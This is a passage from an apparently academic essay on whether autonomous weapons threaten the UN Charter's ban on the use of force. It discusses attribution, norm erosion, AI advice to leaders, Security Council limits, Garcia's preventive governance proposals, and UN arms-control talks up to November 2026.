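Evasion is a more serious problem when the victim can't show who attacked. Suppose a dozen unmarked drones destroy a power station in B. Each was built from parts that anyone can buy, had no radio link, and burned up on impact. If A sent them, it clearly violated Article 2(4). But B must prove that A was responsible before it can use force in self-defence, so the ban restrains B more effectively than it restrains A.

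The United States faced this problem in *Oil Platforms*. It blamed Iran for the mine that hit its warship, but the Court called the evidence "highly suggestive" but not conclusive. That case involved an old-fashioned sea mine, so the problem isn't unique to autonomous weapons. Autonomy would make it worse by removing the radio signals that investigators could trace and the crew they could capture. McFarland says one attraction of these weapons is that they suit covert, low-level force.

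The attacker's own records may not help either. Leys gives the example of the Israeli Harpy, a drone that searches for radar and dives into it. If a Harpy attacked because it had detected a threat, and no other unit had recorded the data, the explosion would destroy the evidence for Israel's claim of self-defence. He argues that a strict objective test would encourage states to build weapons that save their data. This may work for a state that expects to defend its conduct openly, but a state that plans to deny everything has a reason to avoid keeping such data.

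A government whose weapon has been identified could still deny responsibility. Leys expects some to claim that hackers took over the weapon, that the manufacturer was to blame, or that the machine exceeded its authority. Hacking could be a genuine defence if an outsider controlled the weapon. The claim about authority is much weaker, since states are responsible even for soldiers who disobey orders, and it would be odd to hold states less responsible for their equipment.

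A false excuse can sometimes help leaders get out of a crisis. When Iran shot down an American drone in 2019, President Trump suggested that a "loose and stupid" commander had done it by mistake, and Leys thinks leaders could blame a malfunction in the same way. He discusses Rebecca Crootof's proposal for "war torts", under which a state would pay compensation for such an incident without accepting moral blame. This might prevent some wars, but a rich government could also come to treat compensation as the price of a raid.

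Governments can also hand weapons to a militia. Pobjie explains that a state is generally responsible for an armed group's conduct only if it instructs, directs or controls the group, although lesser support can be an indirect use of force. Autonomous weapons could make a militia more dangerous without its sponsor sending trainers or operators, whose presence might prove the connection. Garcia is therefore right that these weapons could help states evade the ban, mainly by making breaches harder to prove.

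### How practice could erode the ban

Political scientists Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss give the most developed account of how autonomous weapons could change the rules over time. *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (2018) defines norms as standards of appropriate behaviour, which need not be laws. It distinguishes fundamental norms, which people defend as morally right, from procedural norms, which organisations follow because they work. When armed forces develop, test and use a weapon, they form habits based on what is efficient. If enough of them adopt the same habits, these start to seem normal, and people may reinterpret a fundamental norm to fit. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms* (2022), Bode and Huelss call this "silent norm-making" because it doesn't require public debate or a new treaty.

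Bode and Huelss (2017) use submarines as a precedent. In the 1930s, states agreed that submarines should not normally sink merchant ships without first getting the people on board to safety. Both sides ignored this in the Second World War. The rule remained law, but the Nuremberg tribunal did not count Admiral Karl Dönitz's breaches of it in his sentence, partly because the British and Americans had fought in a similar way. This is a good example of a rule eroding, but it concerns conduct in war, as does the main case study in the 2022 book, which is about how little control people really have over air-defence systems. Neither shows that a weapon can weaken the rules on starting a war.

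Bode and Huelss use drone strikes as their evidence about those rules. They argue that governments justified the strikes with competing interpretations of the law, including of when a threat is imminent, and that states now agree less about what the law requires. O'Connell describes a well-known strike on 21 August 2015, when a British drone killed Reyaad Khan, a 21-year-old British member of ISIS, and two other men in Syria, although Parliament had voted to restrict Britain's role in the war there. Britain suspected Khan of plotting attacks at home, and Prime Minister David Cameron said the strike was lawful self-defence. O'Connell reads Article 51 more strictly and concludes that it didn't permit the strike, because suspected plots are not an armed attack and Syria had not consented.

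Wide readings of the Charter are much older than armed drones. O'Connell traces them to the 1950s, when the Australian lawyer Julius Stone defended Israel's attack on Egypt with an interpretation that left little of Article 2(4)'s ban on force. Ronald Reagan sent piloted aircraft to bomb Libya in 1986, and Bill Clinton used cruise missiles against targets in Sudan and Afghanistan in 1998. In February 2022 Russia invoked Article 51 for a full-scale invasion by tanks and infantry. The drone precedent also fits rather poorly with the theory that norms form silently, because Cameron defended the strike in public, and Bode and Huelss themselves attribute the new legal disputes to the justifications states gave.

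Governments eroded the ban, but drones probably helped them do so more often. A single raid is easy to treat as an exception, but a years-long campaign with no pilots lost repeatedly forces other governments to either protest or stay silent, and lawyers may later interpret their silence as agreement. Autonomous weapons could extend this pattern if they make such campaigns even easier to sustain.

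The ban itself may not weaken, for two legal reasons. In *Nicaragua*, the Court held that a state that breaks a rule but justifies its conduct by invoking an exception confirms the rule. O'Connell adds that the ban is a peremptory norm, so state practice can't loosen it and the law of self-defence can only become stricter. She notes that Tams, by contrast, thinks practice can widen the exceptions. Even if O'Connell is right, the ban could remain fully valid but stop very few attacks if every government can find a self-defence argument for the strike it wants.

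Governments could use the speed of AI weapons to justify striking earlier. In 2002 the Bush administration claimed that terrorism and modern weapons required a broader idea of an "imminent threat". A government facing swarms that could attack within minutes, without visible preparation, could make the same case. Article 51 requires states to report self-defence to the Security Council, so researchers could check whether such claims become more common and whether other states reject them.

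### AI that advises leaders

Erskine and Miller distinguish two ways in which AI could lead a state into war. The first is automated self-defence, where a machine starts the fighting. They mention Ashley Deeks's scenario in which an autonomous underwater vehicle fails to recognise a warning shot. The second is software that predicts what an enemy will do or recommends a response, but leaves the final decision to a person. They cite reports that companies have already tested AI for anticipating military aggression.

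Garcia's argument about weapons covers the first possibility but largely leaves out the second. A leader who trusts a false prediction of an attack might order an invasion with ordinary soldiers, expecting heavy casualties but sincerely believing the invasion is self-defence. The political damage from losing soldiers, which is central to her argument, might not prevent this war, and a ban on autonomous weapons would not prevent it either. Her later work on AI in nuclear command comes closer to addressing this problem.

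Advice from AI could also weaken the ban by making claims of self-defence harder to check. Erskine and Miller warn that people tend to defer to computers, and that a government relying on an opaque system may be unable to explain why it went to war. If other states accepted "our system predicted an attack" as sufficient evidence, almost any first strike could pass as self-defence. The Court's approach in *Oil Platforms* suggests they should not accept it, because the state claiming self-defence has to prove the facts.

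Erskine and Miller acknowledge that their forecast is speculative, and AI advice could sometimes prevent a war. Vold, a contributor to their special issue, argues that it could help tired or emotional commanders reason better. Leaders have also made disastrous decisions on faulty intelligence without AI, as in Iraq in 2003. But Erskine and Miller are right that diplomats have given this use of AI much less attention than weapons. A non-binding document that 61 states supported at a 2024 summit in Seoul does mention the UN Charter and the risk of a lower threshold for conflict, but it concentrates on combat.

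## Whether limits agreed in advance would protect collective security

Garcia wants states to agree on limits before autonomous weapons spread. Such an agreement could save civilian lives without helping collective security. Its effect on collective security depends on how the Security Council works and what these weapons would change.

### What the Security Council can do

Under Article 39 of the Charter, the Security Council first decides whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then call for provisional measures such as a ceasefire (Article 40), order sanctions that all UN members must apply (Article 41), and use armed force if it thinks sanctions are inadequate (Article 42). The Charter's drafters expected governments to provide the Council with troops, but governments never signed the necessary agreements, so the Council authorises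 willing states to use force instead.

When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the UN Security Council demanded a withdrawal the same day and imposed sanctions four days later. In late November it authorised states to use "all necessary means" if Iraq had not left by 15 January. China abstained, which in practice doesn't count as a veto. In February 2022, by contrast, Russia vetoed a resolution on its own invasion of Ukraine that eleven of the fifteen members supported. A permanent member must abstain from votes on the peaceful settlement of its own disputes, but it may vote on sanctions or force against itself. The General Assembly then condemned the invasion by 141 votes to 5, but it can only recommend action.

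Article 26 also makes the Council responsible for drawing up plans to regulate armaments, though UN members would be free to reject them. The Council has never produced such a plan. Garcia's first premise, that security depends partly on controlling weapons, therefore has a basis in the Charter. But the article assigns the work to a body in which five heavily armed states have a veto.

### Arms races, mistrust and faster crises

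In *The Artificial Intelligence Arms Race* (2019), Justin Haner and Garcia named the United States, China, Russia, South Korea and the European Union as the top competitors in autonomous weapons. The first three are permanent members of the UN Security Council, and the EU then included the other two, Britain and France. Haner and Garcia expected the weapons to spread quickly, including to terrorists and authoritarian rulers.

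Seven years later, activists say that drones able to strike independently have been used in a few conflicts but are not yet widely deployed, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). This shows that the technology is spreading, but it doesn't quite show an arms race, in which each state buys weapons because its rivals do.

There is some evidence of that motive. In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence urged rapid development so that the country could keep up with Russia and China. Garcia told Northeastern Global News that this revived the thinking behind the Cold War, when nuclear arsenals grew to more than 70,000 weapons. But the nuclear race is a poor guide to what a race in autonomous weapons would do. The superpowers built their nuclear weapons without fighting each other directly, partly because a nuclear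 war would have ruined both, whereas Garcia objects that autonomous weapons make fighting easier.

Garcia's argument about secrecy is probably the better one. Writing in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, an annual report from the Global Challenges Foundation, Garcia (2026) argues that governments hide their military AI so closely that rivals assume the worst and build more. This problem is unusually hard to solve for autonomous weapons because much of their autonomy is in software. An inspector can count missiles, but two drones that look identical may differ only in whether they wait for an operator's approval, and a software update could change that overnight.

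Garcia also warns that faster operations could push leaders into approving a strike before they understand the situation. Faster weapons would shorten the time before an attack, when an emergency meeting or a phone call might still prevent it. They would have little effect on the Council's enforcement, which has never been fast. Kuwait was under occupation for almost four months before the Council authorised force.

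Untraceable attacks are a problem for the Council too, though less so than for a court. The Council can find that a series of anonymous raids threatens the peace, and order an investigation, without first proving who sent the drones. But it can hardly impose sanctions on an unknown state.

### Garcia's remedy

In 2016 Garcia defined preventive security governance as writing global norms into agreed rules where such rules are missing or imprecise. The norms may be new, but they should grow out of existing international law. She adapted the idea of prevention from environmental policy. Besides the premise about regulating arms, she assumes that more cooperation and transparency over new weapons lead to more peace, and that a lack of clear rules leads to more insecurity.

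Garcia's claim that every state gains from limits agreed in advance is doubtful for a state that leads in military AI. A government with the best drone swarms would give up some of its advantage by accepting limits, and has good reason to do so only if it expects others to catch up or fears an accident. That would explain why military powers resist a treaty even if they understand its general benefits.

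Garcia gives scientists a large role in persuading states to accept limits, but her sources disagree about what those limits should cover. The AI researchers' open letter covered only offensive weapons, while the campaign groups she cites wanted to stop machines from making any decision to kill, even in defence. She sets out both positions and ends her article with the researchers' version. That version suits an argument about aggression better because it would leave a threatened state its defences, but the same drone can often be used for both attack and defence.

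In her 2023 book, Garcia widened the idea into "common good governance", in which governments and other groups cooperate to create benefits that everyone shares. In her Global Policy review of the book, Allison Pytlak lists the conditions Garcia sets for such cooperation: authoritative knowledge, precautionary rules, communities of experts, cross-border campaign networks, and joint work to create urgency. Garcia's models include the treaties on chemical weapons, outer space and the ozone layer.

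The Montreal Protocol of 1987 gave countries a reason to join that a weapons treaty may lack. It restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that stayed out, and manufacturers found substitutes fairly quickly. But a state benefits from its neighbours' military restraint whether or not it shows any itself, so it may lose nothing by refusing to join a weapons treaty and keeping its weapons.

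Pytlak praised the book's clear explanations and its insider's view of the negotiations. She also found it repetitive in places, and thought it might become outdated and its focus on autonomous weapons might be too narrow for readers interested in military AI generally. She welcomed the comparisons with other treaties but did not ask how well they apply to military rivals. Her review is a friendly one, since she had served on the steering committee of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, whose work the book highlights.

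In her chapter in the 2026 risk report, Garcia recommends confidence-building measures, transparency, legal accountability, technical safeguards and outside oversight. She doesn't include a ban, but the chapter is mainly about software that advises commanders, so this doesn't mean she has given up on a treaty. Confidence-building deals with mistrust more directly than a ban does. In the border example, B could tell A where its automatic guns stand, what sets them off and how to reach the officer who can switch them off. Neither side would have to disarm or need the Council's help. None of this would stop A if it had already decided to attack.

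### What the ban on blinding lasers shows

Garcia admits that "history works against preventive norm making". Treaties usually follow evidence of harm, and it is hard to campaign for victims who don't exist yet. She names two weapons that states banned in advance, expanding bullets in 1899 and blinding lasers in 1998. She is wrong about expanding bullets, because British troops had already fired "dum-dum" bullets on India's north-west frontier. The ban on blinding lasers is a real precedent, although states adopted it in 1995, as a protocol to the CCW, and it took effect in 1998.

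The protocol forbids the use of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. Armies may still use lasers to measure distance, guide bombs and disable optical equipment, even if this blinds someone as a side effect. The protocol defines blindness as an irreversible loss of vision that leaves a person with less than 20/200 eyesight using both eyes.

Some of this also applies to autonomous weapons. The protocol came out of the same forum that now discusses them, and its negotiators acted before armies had used blinding lasers widely, though a Chinese company was already marketing one. They also banned one use of a technology without banning the rest, which matters for AI because it has far more civilian uses than military ones.

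But a blinding laser leaves a distinctive injury that a doctor can examine, whereas a soldier killed by a drone has the same wounds whether software or a human operator chose him. Garcia recognizes part of this difficulty when she writes that earlier treaties mostly targeted weapons for their harmful effects, while this one would have to prohibit delegating the authority to kill. She doesn't explain how anyone would check compliance. Blinding lasers were also easy to give up because armies had many other ways to stop a soldier. A drone that keeps working after the enemy jams its radio link is much harder to replace.

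China's position shows how governments could follow the precedent and still give up very little, by banning weapons that few generals would want. Its 2024 reply to the UN Secretary-General proposed a ban on "unacceptable" systems modelled on the laser protocol, according to Automated Decision Research's *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024). A paper China submitted in Geneva in 2022 described unacceptable weapons as ones that, among other things, nobody can switch off and that keep learning by themselves.

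The laser ban is also part of humanitarian law. It spares soldiers a cruel injury but doesn't address whether their governments should be at war. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which Garcia discusses in connection with cyberspace, fits her argument about international order better. Its parties agreed not to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, which kept one kind of military competition from spreading. Both superpowers joined, but neither was relying on such weapons at the time. Garcia's summary suggests that the treaty bans all weapons in space, which it doesn't.

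### Objections to a ban

The permanent members of the Security Council include leading developers of autonomous weapons, and each could veto any attempt to enforce a ban against itself or an ally. A veto has already hindered enforcement of the chemical weapons ban. After a sarin attack near Damascus in 2013, Syria joined the treaty, and the Council unanimously required it to destroy its stockpile. In 2017, international investigators blamed Syria for another sarin attack, and Russia vetoed the renewal of their mandate. The ban still led Syria to give up the stockpile it had declared, but the Council could enforce it only while the permanent members agreed.

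A treaty can also work without the great powers. The United States, Russia and China never joined the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, yet the trade in mines shrank and most states gave them up. In 2025, however, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland moved to leave the treaty. All five border Russia, which had kept its mines, and they no longer felt safe without their own.

In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman argued that the least scrupulous governments would ignore a ban on autonomous weapons. They also argued that weapons become autonomous in small steps, so it is hard to say where a ban should begin. They preferred to develop standards gradually within the existing laws of war.

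Their point about scrupulous states is a particular problem for Garcia's argument. If law-abiding states give up autonomous weapons and an aggressor keeps them, the result is the most dangerous case in the earlier table. A poorly observed ban could therefore produce more violations of Article 2(4) than no ban. Limiting the treaty to offensive weapons would reduce this risk. So would letting it take effect only once certain military powers had joined, although any one of them could then delay it by not joining.

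O'Connell argues in *Banning Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that states that deploy these weapons despite a ban will simply be lawbreakers, and that the novelty of the technology will not excuse them. People also said that restrictions on bombing from aeroplanes were pointless, and she thinks such arguments helped governments to accept weapons regardless of the law. She is right that a law can be worth having even if some states break it, but it does little to help a country that has disarmed and then faces an invasion.

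Other opponents say that humanitarian law and national weapons reviews are enough. The United States, Russia and Israel have defended the existing law, and Canada told the Secretary-General that it was unclear which gaps a new treaty would fill. O'Connell replies that the American case rests on machines reducing civilian casualties and does not address whether a state may use force in the first place. That is correct, but the gap is only in humanitarian law, because the Charter already forbids aggression with any weapon. A treaty might give states a reason to comply with the Charter if it removed some of the weapons that make aggression tempting.

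O'Connell's own legal argument goes further. She derives a ban from the prohibition on force and the right to life, which she regards as permanent principles of natural law that states cannot reinterpret. She argues that nobody can predict what a learning weapon will do, so nobody can be sure it won't start an illegal war. She concludes that using such weapons is already unlawful and that an express ban would mainly educate people about this.

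Garcia's argument depends on her description of the weapons as machines that roam without limits of time or place and can override their original restrictions as they learn. A drone with a fixed target area and software that stops learning before launch doesn't fit that description, and the Zaporizhzhia drone probably didn't either. Her conclusion that the law on force already bans the whole class of weapons is also hard to reconcile with the International Court of Justice's opinion on nuclear weapons.

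Garcia's moral argument would apply even if better software made the weapons predictable. She compares killing by machine to the automated slaughter of cattle, where no human conscience attends to each death, and argues that respect for human dignity requires a person to be present at the decision to kill. Because this applies equally to a country defending itself, it is an objection to the weapons and not specifically to aggression.

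Another fair objection is that the Council was failing long before these weapons existed. O'Connell expects no major authorisation of force for the foreseeable future, because China and Russia believe that NATO abused the Council's authorisation to use force in Libya in 2011, and because Russia's attacks on Ukraine in 2014 and 2022 deepened the divisions. A ban on these weapons would not resolve these disputes. Garcia could answer that limits on weapons matter more when the Council is deadlocked, because states then have fewer other protections. That is reasonable, but it treats a treaty as a partial substitute for collective security and does not show that the treaty would protect the Council's work.

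### The UN talks up to November 2026

In December 2023, the General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons, with 152 states in favor, and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. Automated Decision Research, part of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, counted 58 replies from states and groups of states. Of these, 35 clearly supported a binding treaty and 47 supported some form of prohibition or regulation.

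States said little about the ban on force in this exercise. The UN Secretary-General's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), which summarises the replies, lists the Charter first among the sources of law that states consider applicable. But a state can accept that the Charter applies to these weapons without thinking that they endanger it. Governments tended to describe the danger of war as a security problem. Argentina, for example, mentioned the maintenance of peace, and China a new arms race. China also warned that sweeping restrictions could weaken states' legitimate defence, which is close to an argument from Article 51.

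The closest match to Garcia's claim is the chair's summary of a conference that Austria hosted in April 2024. The summary, which 32 states had endorsed by that August, warned of "lowering the political threshold to use force" and of machines escalating a conflict between themselves. Yet in its own reply, Austria asked for a treaty based on humanitarian, human rights and criminal law, and left out the law on resort to force.

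States later took up the worry about starting wars in a UN General Assembly resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, adopted in December 2025. They listed an arms race, miscalculation and a lower threshold for conflict among the weapons' possible consequences, but only in the preamble, which doesn't require any action. In the operative part, they urged further exchanges to safeguard peace and security but left the drafting of rules to the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

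That choice of forum narrows what a treaty could do. The CCW regulates weapons in armed conflict, and O'Connell points out that it doesn't deal with the decision to use force. The government experts' draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), had a phrase in square brackets that would confine its definition to the convention's scope. Such a treaty could limit which robots A's army may use against B. The Charter would still govern A's decision to attack, although the treaty might make some attacks harder by banning the most convenient weapons.

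The experts agreed on a text in September 2026. The Express Tribune (2026) reported that Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken it, and that Lex International, which funds advocacy on the issue, also named India and Israel as key opponents of negotiations. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, then proposed that the CCW's review conference in November open negotiations.

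Russia blocked the conference's agenda on the first day. The conference ended early on 21 November after Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. The parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years, but did not settle whether it would be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

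Julien Thoni, the Swiss diplomat who presided over the talks, said the next stage should establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which states can regulate (The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026)). The work up to 2028 will therefore probably concentrate on conduct in war. Because the CCW decides by consensus, any of its 128 parties can veto a decision, a power that only five states have in the Security Council. In her 2026 chapter, Garcia suggests moving the talks to the General Assembly, where a two-thirds majority would be enough, but she concedes that the major military powers might not take part.
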